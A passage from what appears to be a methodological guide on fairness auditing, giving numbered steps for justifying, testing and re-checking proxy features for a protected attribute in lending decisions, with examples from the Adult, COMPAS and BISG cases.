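2. **Give a reason for each feature.** Record who proposed it and what evidence shows that it tracks the attribute. Zhao and colleagues gave no specific reason for six of their nine features, and one of those six was age.
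3. **Record the exemptions.** List any feature left off because it is a legitimate ground for the decision, and say who decided. Kilbertus and colleagues showed that data alone can't settle this.
4. **Test the list on a sample.** Collect the attribute for some applicants by a lawful route and write down why this was necessary. Measure the listed features, the unlisted features and all of them together. On Adult, this would have cast doubt on age and drawn attention to type of employer. If no sample is available, record that the effect on the gap is unknown.
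5. **Check who the proxy gets wrong.** Within each real group, compare outcomes for people it identifies correctly and people it misses. An accurate proxy can still misstate a gap if these outcomes differ.
6. **Try other lists.** Drop each feature in turn, and include some random lists as a control. On Adult the random lists did about as well as the experts' choice, while on COMPAS they achieved almost nothing.
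7. **Look for people the correction harms.** Measure the gaps for other protected attributes, and review applicants who went from approval to refusal. Correcting for one attribute substantially widened the gap for another in 29% of Chen, Sarro and colleagues' cases.
8. **Repeat the tests when the applicants or inputs change.** BISG overestimated the number of Black mortgage applicants because its census figures described all adults, and a list that worked for last year's borrowers could fail in a similar way when the lender enters a new market.
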